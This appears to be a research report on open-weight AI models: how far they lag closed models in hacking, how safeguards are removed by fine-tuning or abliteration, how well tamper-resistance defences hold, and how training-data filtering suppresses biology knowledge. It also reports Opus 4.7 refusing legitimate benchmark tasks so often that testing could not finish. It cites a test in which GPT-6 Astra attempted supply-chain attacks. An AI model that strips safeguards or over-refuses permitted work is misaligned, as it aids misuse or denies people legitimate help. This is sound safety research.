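Suppose that open-weight models always reach a given level of capability exactly five months after closed-weight ones. If closed-weight models stopped improving for a long stretch, open-weight models would do the same five months later. If closed-weight models leapt ahead in April, open-weight models would leap ahead in September. The lag would be five months throughout, so anyone who tracked only the lag would miss these changes in the pace of progress.

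In June 2026, the best open-weight model averaged 11 steps on an undefended network. In July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 on the same network and completed every step once. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro could sometimes take over a network with antivirus on every machine. Faisal reports that the institute expects open-weight models to match today's closed-weight frontier during 2027, which would make abilities like those of the Astra models on Zero Energy available to anyone.

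Open-weight models can become more dangerous each month and still fall further behind in ability, even if their lag in months stays constant. The institute estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a figure that replaced a November 2025 estimate of eight months, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the best open-weight model is five months behind, it can handle tasks about 65% as long as the best closed-weight model can with a doubling time of eight months, but only about 48% as long with a doubling time of 4.7 months.

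### Other estimates

Several other organisations have estimated the lag, either for hacking or for general ability.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
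| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on networks | About 4½ to 5 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Average of the best models since January | General ability | 4 months |

Lyptus measured models' time horizons, the length of hacking task they can complete, and estimated the lag at 5.7 months. At the low end, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available models on Artificial Analysis's general benchmarks.

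CAISI's estimate is the closest thing to an independent check on the institute's July result. The institute had run GLM-5.2 through other companies' services, while CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. CAISI also used different tasks, including 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. Both organisations concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, so the four-month figure doesn't seem to depend on how the institute ran the model or which puzzles it used. But the institute found a lag of almost seven months on long attacks through a network, and neither CAISI's challenges nor ExploitBench requires such attacks.

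CAISI combines its benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method assigns a difficulty to each task and an ability to each model, and the difference between the two determines the model's chance of success. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. The combined score is steadier than a single benchmark, but it still depends on which benchmarks are included. For example, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57.2% to 40.7%, but GPT-5.5 won on the capture-the-flag challenges by 70.5% to 65.6%, so which of them counts as the frontier model would depend on the test used.

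CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI's two estimates put open-weight models further behind in hacking than in general ability. Some of this disagreement may come from contaminated benchmarks, whose problems or solutions have got into a model's training data, so that the model can partly remember the answers. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private set of tasks in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

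On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. The gap was wider on PortBench, where they scored 41.7% and 60.7%. The narrower gap on SWE-Bench Verified could come from contamination, or from scores bunching together as a test gets too easy. Either effect makes the lag look shorter, and general indexes that rely on popular public tests are exposed to both. This is a reason to treat Raschka's three months as a low estimate, and certainly not to apply it to hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro never broke into Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra did so every time, even though Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index.

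Some of the disagreement comes from the date each estimate counts back from. Barry's October estimate for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed-weight models of six to seven months earlier. If that is counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, the comparison is with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Counting from October gives March or April, which would fit better with Anthropic's view that GLM-5.3 resembles Mythos Preview. A lag measured to the present day also grows until the next strong open-weight model comes out, while one measured to the release date stays fixed. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, this choice alone could change the estimate by about six weeks, the time between its release and Raschka's calculation on 3 December.

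The estimates of the lag agree fairly well. Those for hacking all fall between four and seven months, but they aren't independent because they share some models and benchmarks. None of the estimates is precise enough to show whether the lag shrank or grew by a month during 2026.

### What a lag in months leaves out

A lag compares models with each other but doesn't measure the damage they can do. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for six recent releases of the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before it ships them to users, and the model worked backwards from these fixes to the flaws. A user could have lost files, passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in just by loading a web page. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

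GLM-5.3 was already good enough for that attack, whether it is four months behind the frontier or seven. The experiment also complicates the idea that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which is a good use of a head start. But a public fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then use an open-weight model to exploit it on any machine that hasn't installed the update. Defenders need to get updates out in days, and a lag of several months doesn't help them do that.

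The same lag in months also means a larger gap in ability when frontier models improve faster, so a lag that falls from eight months to four need not mean that open-weight models have narrowed that gap. Epoch AI found that the average general lag of four months in 2026 corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out roughly eight months apart, in August 2025 and April 2026.

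Most of these comparisons use closed-weight models with their outer safeguards disabled. This is the right way to measure a model's maximum capability, but few attackers have access to such a version. Someone who can't get past the filters on Mythos 5 gains nothing from its hacking ability, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may be the most capable hacking tool available to them, even if it is five months behind. Running it takes a lot of hardware, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer's graphics card. A criminal group could rent the necessary servers, but a teenager with a laptop would need a company to host the model, and that company could choose to monitor its customers.

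Future lags may be harder to measure. Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, so that benchmark now has the same ceiling problem as the institute's narrow tasks. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had, for the first time, released a model without submitting it to the institute. The institute could still use the public version like any other customer, but the safeguards would hide some of the model's ability, so an open-weight model might seem to have caught up when it hadn't.

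### Biology and chemistry

None of the institute's main publications on open-weight models gives a comparable lag for biology or chemistry. AISI warned in July that its hacking results do not support conclusions about other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it measured only how often the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

CAISI's general science tests provide weak evidence about the lag. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests the best open-weight model had more or less caught up on exam questions. But GPQA is public and nearly every model scores above 90%, so it has the same two faults that make lags look short. It also doesn't test whether a model can help someone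 through laboratory work that keeps going wrong.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. "A few months" is too vague to compare with the institute's figures. Defenders would also find a biology lag harder to use than a hacking one, because they can patch software within months of a warning, while stockpiling vaccines or tightening checks on DNA orders generally takes much longer.

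## How safeguards are removed from a downloaded model and how this is tested

Users who download a model can remove both the safeguards that its developer trained into the weights and the separate filter that some developers publish with their models.

### Filters and refusals

A filter on a private machine runs only if the owner starts it, so removing it takes no skill. AISI still sees some value in publishing filters with open-weight models, because the filters can prevent accidental harm, hinder people with little technical knowledge, and be built into other companies' products. The French company Mistral released such a filter, Shieldstral, in 2026, according to The Next Web.

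Undoing refusal training means altering the model's weights, usually by fine-tuning it on examples of compliance. This takes few examples. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which ten examples were enough to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5, a closed-weight model that outsiders could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service.

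Removing safeguards also takes little computing power. One popular technique leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Another, abliteration, needs no further training, because the user finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppresses it.

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because someone else has already done it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Four of the paper's 22 authors worked at the institute.

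Developers can also remove safeguards by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model fine-tuned on harmless data for a new job can start answering requests it used to refuse. This is probably because the harmless data contain no refusals, so nothing in the new training preserves that behaviour. A bank that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents therefore needs to test the model's refusals again rather than rely on the original developer's results.

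### Why the suppressed knowledge comes back

The leading explanation is that a model gets its knowledge in pretraining, and later training mostly changes whether the model uses it. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, "creating the illusion that they have been modified". On this account, refusal training leaves the model's knowledge of pathogens intact, so further fine-tuning only has to remove the wrapper.

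The best evidence comes from tests of unlearning methods, which go further than training a model to refuse. They are meant to delete knowledge from a finished model, so that it couldn't reveal that knowledge even if it complied. Che and colleagues applied eight of these methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They then tested the model with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biothreat proxy knowledge, which is fairly harmless biology knowledge that researchers measure in place of knowledge useful for weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 70%, while the best version from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%, as if the knowledge had been deleted.

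The researchers then fine-tuned these models for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after processing a batch of examples. Every model that had stayed useful after unlearning regained more than 30 percentage points. With six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples restored more than 25 points.

A model could hardly learn that much biology from 64 passages, so most of it must already have been in the weights. Prompting recovered some of it without changing the model. One unlearned model's score rose from 24% to 38% when the researchers added text that they had optimised to work with any question.

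Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, which weakens this evidence because the models may have learned a little from them as well as recalling what they already knew. But O'Brien and colleagues found that models that never saw such material in pretraining resist fine-tuning for far longer, as the explanation predicts.

### Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training

Two methods are designed to deepen the suppression, and researchers regard them as the strongest defences a developer can add after pretraining. Both work on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text as it passes through the model's layers.

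Circuit breaking, which some papers call representation rerouting, uses one set of harmless texts and one set of harmful texts. The training program compares the activations of the model in training with those of the original. For harmless text, it penalises any difference, to keep the model working normally. For harmful text, it penalises similarity until the new activations are orthogonal to the old ones. Two lists of numbers are orthogonal if multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero, as with (3, 1) and (−1, 3). The later layers were trained to process the old activations, and the aim is to disrupt that processing so much that the model can't produce a useful answer to a harmful request.

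In latent adversarial training, the training program repeatedly searches for a small change to the model's activations that would make it misbehave, applies that change, and trains the model to behave well despite it. A developer cannot list every prompt that might bring out a hidden ability, but many of those prompts may change the activations in similar ways. A model trained to resist such changes should also resist the prompts, and perhaps some fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues also combined this method with circuit breaking, and the combination did about as well as circuit breaking alone, though it tended to resist some prompt attacks more strongly.

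Che and colleagues ranked unlearning methods by a score that rewards lost biothreat proxy knowledge and penalises lost usefulness:

score = (fall in WMDP-Bio − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio − chance)

General ability is a weighted average of three standard tests, with a test of conversation making up half the weight. A perfect method, which reduces the model to guessing on WMDP-Bio and harms nothing else, scores 1. Before the researchers attacked the models, circuit breaking had the highest score of the eight methods. It cut WMDP-Bio from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, for a score of (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96.

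| Model | WMDP-Bio score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

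Circuit breaking lowered the model's score by 44 points. Prompts raised it by only two points, but tampering raised it by 40. Circuit breaking is therefore a much better defence for a closed-weight model, whose users can only send prompts, than for one that people can download.

O'Brien and colleagues cite this study as showing that circuit breaking was the best available method for tamper resistance. The table doesn't fully support this, because tampering recovered less harmful knowledge from the model trained with RMU, an older method that drives the activations for harmful text towards random values. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU did not improve its tamper resistance, although that method's designers had reported modest gains. The comparison is rough because it uses the version of each model with the best balance of unlearning and usefulness, which may not be the most resistant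 version.

TAR, which was designed specifically to withstand fine-tuning, was the only method that clearly did. But it also damaged the model so badly that its writing was often not fluent. Such resistance has little value, because a developer could protect the public equally well by not releasing the model.

### Claimed and measured resistance

The designers of these defences have often reported much better results than others could reproduce. Casper and colleagues write that research papers commonly claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. When independent teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best resisted several hundred steps, and many failed within dozens. AISI had said in August 2025 that a few dozen examples could undo current methods within minutes.

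This contrast compares training steps with training examples, and one step can process many examples. At 64 examples a step, 300 steps would cover 19,200 examples, which is within the range that the designers claim. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, and if that is right, the gap is very large. The clearest evidence therefore comes from experiments that count both, such as the one by Che and colleagues, which needed at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

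One reason for inflated claims is that designers tend to train a defence against a narrow class of attacks, so it may do well in tests that resemble its training but fail against other attacks. Fine-tuning also involves many settings, such as how large each adjustment should be, and a defence that works against one setting can fail against another. A designer who tests only a few settings will report a success, even though an attacker can keep trying others until one works.

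In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. To imitate a persistent attacker, they ran an automatic search with 40 trials for each attack on each model, or 360 trials per model. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra defences, including circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR.

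An automatic grader scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. This excluded attacks that made the model comply with everything but damaged its abilities too much for it to be of real help.

All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. The most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training examples with the kinds of tricks used in jailbreak prompts. Choosing the best of 360 attempts raises a score slightly by luck, but an attacker would also pick the best attempt.

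The models in these experiments are far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Fine-tuning a model of that size takes much more hardware, and the cost may keep out amateurs. This protects much less than it seems to, because only one capable group has to do the work before everyone else can download the result. For smaller models, Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether having to collect suitable training data would slow an attacker much.

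### Refusals in tests of released models

Testers of recent open-weight models have hardly needed to tamper with them. AISI's July 2026 study of hacking found that safeguards barely hindered testing. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow cyber task, mainly in reverse engineering, but the testers overcame this by repeating the request a few times. NIST reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a network in the joint British and American test. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in the December tests.

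This is consistent with Moonshot's claim that it reduced the model's hacking ability, a claim also reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Reducing an ability is different from training a model to refuse. But the model matched Claude Mythos 5 on the institute's new ranges, so either the reduction was modest, or it affected skills that those ranges don't test, such as developing exploits.

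SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. According to The Next Web, the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

A model that attempts a capture-the-flag hacking puzzle is not necessarily failing to follow its training, because these puzzles are legitimate exercises and security professionals do the same work as attackers. Accepting every dual-use biology task is harder to justify, although that also depends on how dangerous the tasks were. Opus 4.7's refusals also had a drawback, since it would presumably have refused defenders with an honest reason to ask.

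The tamper resistance of these particular models therefore hardly matters for misuse in hacking, because the models never applied a safeguard that an attacker would have to spend time removing. It would begin to matter if developers of open-weight models trained in stronger refusals or tried to suppress dangerous knowledge.

### What tampering tests add

Most safety testing consists of giving a model prompts and grading its answers. This can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> different strings of 20 tokens. The model could therefore give worse answers than any the testers find.

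Attackers can also modify an open-weight model. In a tampering test, testers therefore modify the model before measuring what it can do. They may fine-tune it, disturb its activations or remove some of its weights. The institute calls an assessment in which testers can modify the model as well as query it a full-access audit. In August 2025 it named these audits and training-data filtering as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models. It called testing after adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases".

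Che and colleagues compare this to structural engineering, where a building must withstand loads several times heavier than any expected in use. They also wanted to know whether tampering could reveal something about undiscovered jailbreaks, which would make it useful for closed-weight models. Two of the paper's 15 authors listed the institute as an affiliation.

The researchers saved eight versions of each unlearned model from different points in its training and added a single version released by another team, for a total of 65. They attacked each version in 11 ways, five that used only prompts and six that altered the model. For 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack.

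The institute's staff then tested the same 65 models with private prompt-based attacks, which they did not reveal to the other authors. Fine-tuning did as well as or better than these attacks on 60 of the models. It therefore gave a cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar jailbreak could achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit, because it fell short on the other five.

Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked. This suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses and that a tester could learn most of what matters from a small but varied selection of them. Tampering results also helped the researchers predict how badly a model would do against its worst prompt attack. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83.

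The team repeated the work with nine models that other groups had fine-tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests robustly. Tampering succeeded against all the safety methods, and was again usually more effective than prompts. Every model in both experiments descended from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the 65 cases are much weaker evidence than 65 independent ones would be, and a model with a different design could behave differently.

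A tampering test still gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because someone with better data, more skill or a larger budget than the testers might get further. The limit can also go out of date. A published model stays in circulation while the methods for improving it get better, so a model that was harmless when tested might later become less so.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

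OpenAI carried out the most thorough public test of this kind before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that malicious users could fine-tune the model, so a risk assessment should include the changes they could feasibly make.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a strong opponent, a group with expertise in machine learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers, all at OpenAI, played this role themselves, using the company's most effective training methods. These were forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.

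The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0% without any loss of general ability. OpenAI had given the model extensive safety training, so this is strong evidence that a well-resourced group can remove nearly all of a model's refusals.

Next they tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology. They trained it to search the web and to solve biology problems from public and internal collections. They also had another model insert mistakes into laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. The fine-tuned model beat o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed-weight models, by one point on a test of practical laboratory know-how, but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests.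 On a separate set of tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

Training the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges did very little to improve its hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but would probably expose an attacker on a live network.

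OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed some things because their training sets were fairly small and they gave the model only basic tools. They also did not try to restore the biological material that OpenAI had partly filtered out of the pretraining data, though an attacker might. This omission matters most if harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

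The comparison with other open-weight models may have exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what people could already download, because only gpt-oss received the malicious fine-tuning. The other models would probably have scored higher after the same treatment. Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on that comparison alone, since a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each was only slightly more capable than the last.

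### Which developers report such tests

Few other developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, each from a different organisation, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Z.ai. They found a tampering test only for gpt-oss. None of the ten developers mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, in some cases in only a sentence or two. Developers may also do work that they don't publish.

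The survey ended in October 2025, before the release of any of the open-weight models that the institute discussed in its 2026 studies. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This delay and Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability are signs that the developers took the risk seriously, but neither developer reported adversarial fine-tuning in its announcement. Someone with the weights might be able to restore a reduced ability through training. The Next Web reported that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

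This leaves the institute and other outsiders to do the testing after release. The institute's published hacking tests of open-weight models did not include adversarial fine-tuning, so they too give a lower limit on what an attacker could do with those models.

### Harm from altered models

The clearest evidence that people use altered open-weight models for harm comes from image generation. Casper and colleagues report that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, citing a 2025 study by Hawkins and colleagues and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. Offenders fine-tune a general image model to produce material its developer never intended, then share the altered version.

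This evidence is about which tools offenders use, so it doesn't show how much less material there would be if no developer had published an image model's weights. Some offenders would have looked for other means. But an offender with a private copy avoids the controls of a closed-weight service. The case also shows that widespread misuse doesn't require a frontier model. Stable Diffusion 1, which dates from 2022 and is still in use, is one of the models that researchers associate with sexual deepfakes and similar abuse.

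Casper and colleagues also reviewed the documentation for a handful of image and video models that people commonly use to make deepfakes. Only two of the developers mentioned choosing their training data with safety in mind, and none reported a tampering test. Websites that host models ban abusive versions, but they struggle to reliably find and remove these from the enormous number of models that users upload.

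There is less evidence for text models. Researchers have found versions fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and the thousands of models without refusals show demand, though many people who download them may just dislike being refused or want to write violent fiction. An altered model shows that misuse is possible, but investigators would need to trace a particular crime to it to show that it made a difference. That is difficult when the model runs on a private computer and keeps no record that anyone else can see.

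## How the Deep Ignorance study filtered its training data

If a model picks up dangerous knowledge in pretraining and later training only hides it, a developer could try leaving the dangerous text out of the training data. The *Deep Ignorance* study, by EleutherAI, the institute and the University of Oxford, tested this with biology. The team published it in August 2025 and revised it in February 2026. They hypothesised that attackers would find it much harder to teach a model knowledge it had never learned than to recover knowledge that later training had suppressed.

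### Origin of the study

The idea came from Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director. Goldman (2025) reported in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* that the question had long intrigued her. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the filtering and pretraining. Stephen Casper of the institute led the experiments with other safeguards and the attacks on the finished models. The advisers were Biderman, Geoffrey Irving of the institute, and Yarin Gal, who works at both Oxford and the institute.

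Testing data filtering properly means training several models from scratch, which few universities or non-profits can afford. Companies have the money, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that they have reasons to keep their training data secret, including competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. OpenAI and some other developers had mentioned filtering out harmful text, but none had published how they did it, how much they removed and what difference it made.

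The team worked with biothreat proxy knowledge, which is fairly harmless, so it could publish its models, code and results. It still withheld the documents that the filter removed.

### The keyword list and the classifier

To build a filter, the team needed examples of what to remove. The creators of WMDP, the test set that includes WMDP-Bio, had already published 24,453 biology papers containing proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. The first group includes the papers that the WMDP-Bio questions were based on. The filter therefore targeted almost exactly the material that the test covers, and a developer whose filter matched the test less closely might get weaker results.

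The filter starts with a list of keywords. The team used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to extract specialist terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers and then to check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They held back other proxy papers for testing. They kept 6,178 terms that were common enough in the proxy papers compared with the general papers. Many are ordinary scientific vocabulary, such as "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine".

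A program searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two stay in the training data. If a document has two or more, the program either deletes it or passes it to a classifier, depending on the version of the filter.

The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned to estimate how likely a document is to contain proxy knowledge. The expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, but the web also contains lectures, news stories and exam questions on the same subjects. The team therefore used one Llama model to rewrite papers in those forms and another to label about 75,000 web pages that the keyword list had flagged. In total, they trained the classifier on 198,184 documents.

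O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the filtering with three simplified examples. A sentence about the philosopher Albert Camus contains no listed term, so it stays in the training data. Advice to cover your cough mentions pathogens, so it goes to the classifier, which keeps it. A text that begins to list the steps for creating a pathogen also goes to the classifier, which removes it.

The classifier used a very strict threshold, removing a document if the estimated probability was above 1.05%. It checked long documents in pieces and removed the whole document if any piece crossed the threshold.

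### What happens to 1,000 documents

The team trained its models in two stages, first on web pages and then on a smaller collection with much more scientific text. In the first stage, about 916 of every 1,000 documents passed the keyword search, and the other 84 had two or more listed terms. The study's two main filters, which the team called strong and weak, both deleted all 84 without using the classifier.

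Most of those 84 are probably harmless. Llama labelled only about 11% of the flagged web pages (8,538 out of 74,865) as containing proxy knowledge, even though its instructions were to include borderline cases. At that rate, about 10 of the 84 documents contain proxy knowledge. The team also tried an "extra weak" filter, which sent flagged documents to the classifier and removed only those with a probability above one half. It removed about 9 documents in every 1,000, close to the estimate from Llama's labels, though the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

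The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* describes the removed text, 8–9% of the dataset, as "only the relevant materials". The labels suggest that closer to 1% of the dataset was relevant and that the rest of the removed text was not.

The two main filters differ in how they handle the documents that the keyword search flags, which are about 94 in every 1,000. The strong filter deletes all of them, while the weak filter sends them to the classifier, which deletes about 50 and keeps the other 44.

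| Model | First stage (500 billion tokens) | Second stage (50 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | Nothing removed | Nothing removed |
| Weak filter | Keyword list alone; 8.42% of documents removed | Keyword list and classifier; 4.96% removed |
| Strong filter | Keyword list alone; 8.42% removed | Keyword list alone; 9.36% removed |

The strong filter skips the classifier because a second check can only restore documents that the keyword list removed, and some of those will contain proxy knowledge. The team preferred losing useful text to letting proxy knowledge through. In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of those with proxy knowledge. A keyword search also takes much less computing power than a classifier.

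The team looked at a small random sample of what the weak filter removed in the second stage, after the classifier's check. It included a news story about oil prices and the Omicron variant, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a question about protecting software from being copied. A model can easily do without these, but losing the medical texts in the sample matters more. They included a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients and an article on combining antibiotics, all of which would be useful to a model that answers doctors' questions.

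The team did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have taken too much work. It judged the filter by what the finished models had learned.

### How the team trained the models

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as one of EleutherAI's earlier Pythia models. The first stage of training used 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a collection of about 410 million English web pages.

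The second stage, often called annealing, used 50 billion tokens. Half came from additional web pages. The rest included 11.5 billion tokens of academic papers, 8.4 billion of instruction-following exercises, and smaller amounts from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The team included more science than usual because an unfiltered model that knew little biology would have made a poor comparison.

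Apart from the filtering, every model was trained the same way. Filtering left less text, so the filtered models were trained on some of it twice to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens. It is therefore reasonable to attribute large differences in the models' scores to the filter. Small differences are harder to interpret because two training runs with identical settings can give slightly different results, and EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page lists only one model for each combination of filters.

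The models are useful for experiments but not as products. They are weaker than other models of their size because the team trained them only until the baseline scored above 50% on WMDP-Bio, and used the rest of its computing budget for filtering experiments. They also weren't trained as assistants, so they don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves.

### The cost of filtering

The team estimated the computing needed to train one model by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by 8.32, the number of operations per parameter and token that it had measured on its own hardware:

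8.32 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations

The version of the filter that used the most compute ran the classifier in both stages and needed about 2.62 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or 0.83% of the training total. About half of those operations came from using Llama to generate examples for the classifier. The weak filter needed 0.61% of the training total. Filtering all the text took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, while training a model took about five days on 128 of them.

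The percentage should fall for larger models, because the compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model trained on it. If a developer trained a model ten times larger on the same text, filtering would add less than 0.1%.

These figures don't include the expert work behind the labelled papers. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, which also cover subjects other than biology. A developer who wanted to filter a subject without such a collection would have to make one first. Filtering also can't be added to a finished model, so a developer who finds a gap in the filter after pretraining has to pretrain again to close it. The computing contract for the study's pretraining runs came to $476,000, even though the models were small.

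### Measuring what the models knew

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions on subjects such as viruses, the history of biological weapons and methods for altering genomes. The questions test factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

The test also has a serious flaw as a measure of ignorance, because someone who knows no biology can score well above chance. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the team gave three language models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%.

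Without seeing the questions, all three models chose the right answer to 405 of them. Random guessing would have produced about 20 such cases. The team removed those 405 and used the remaining 868 as a harder multiple-choice test.

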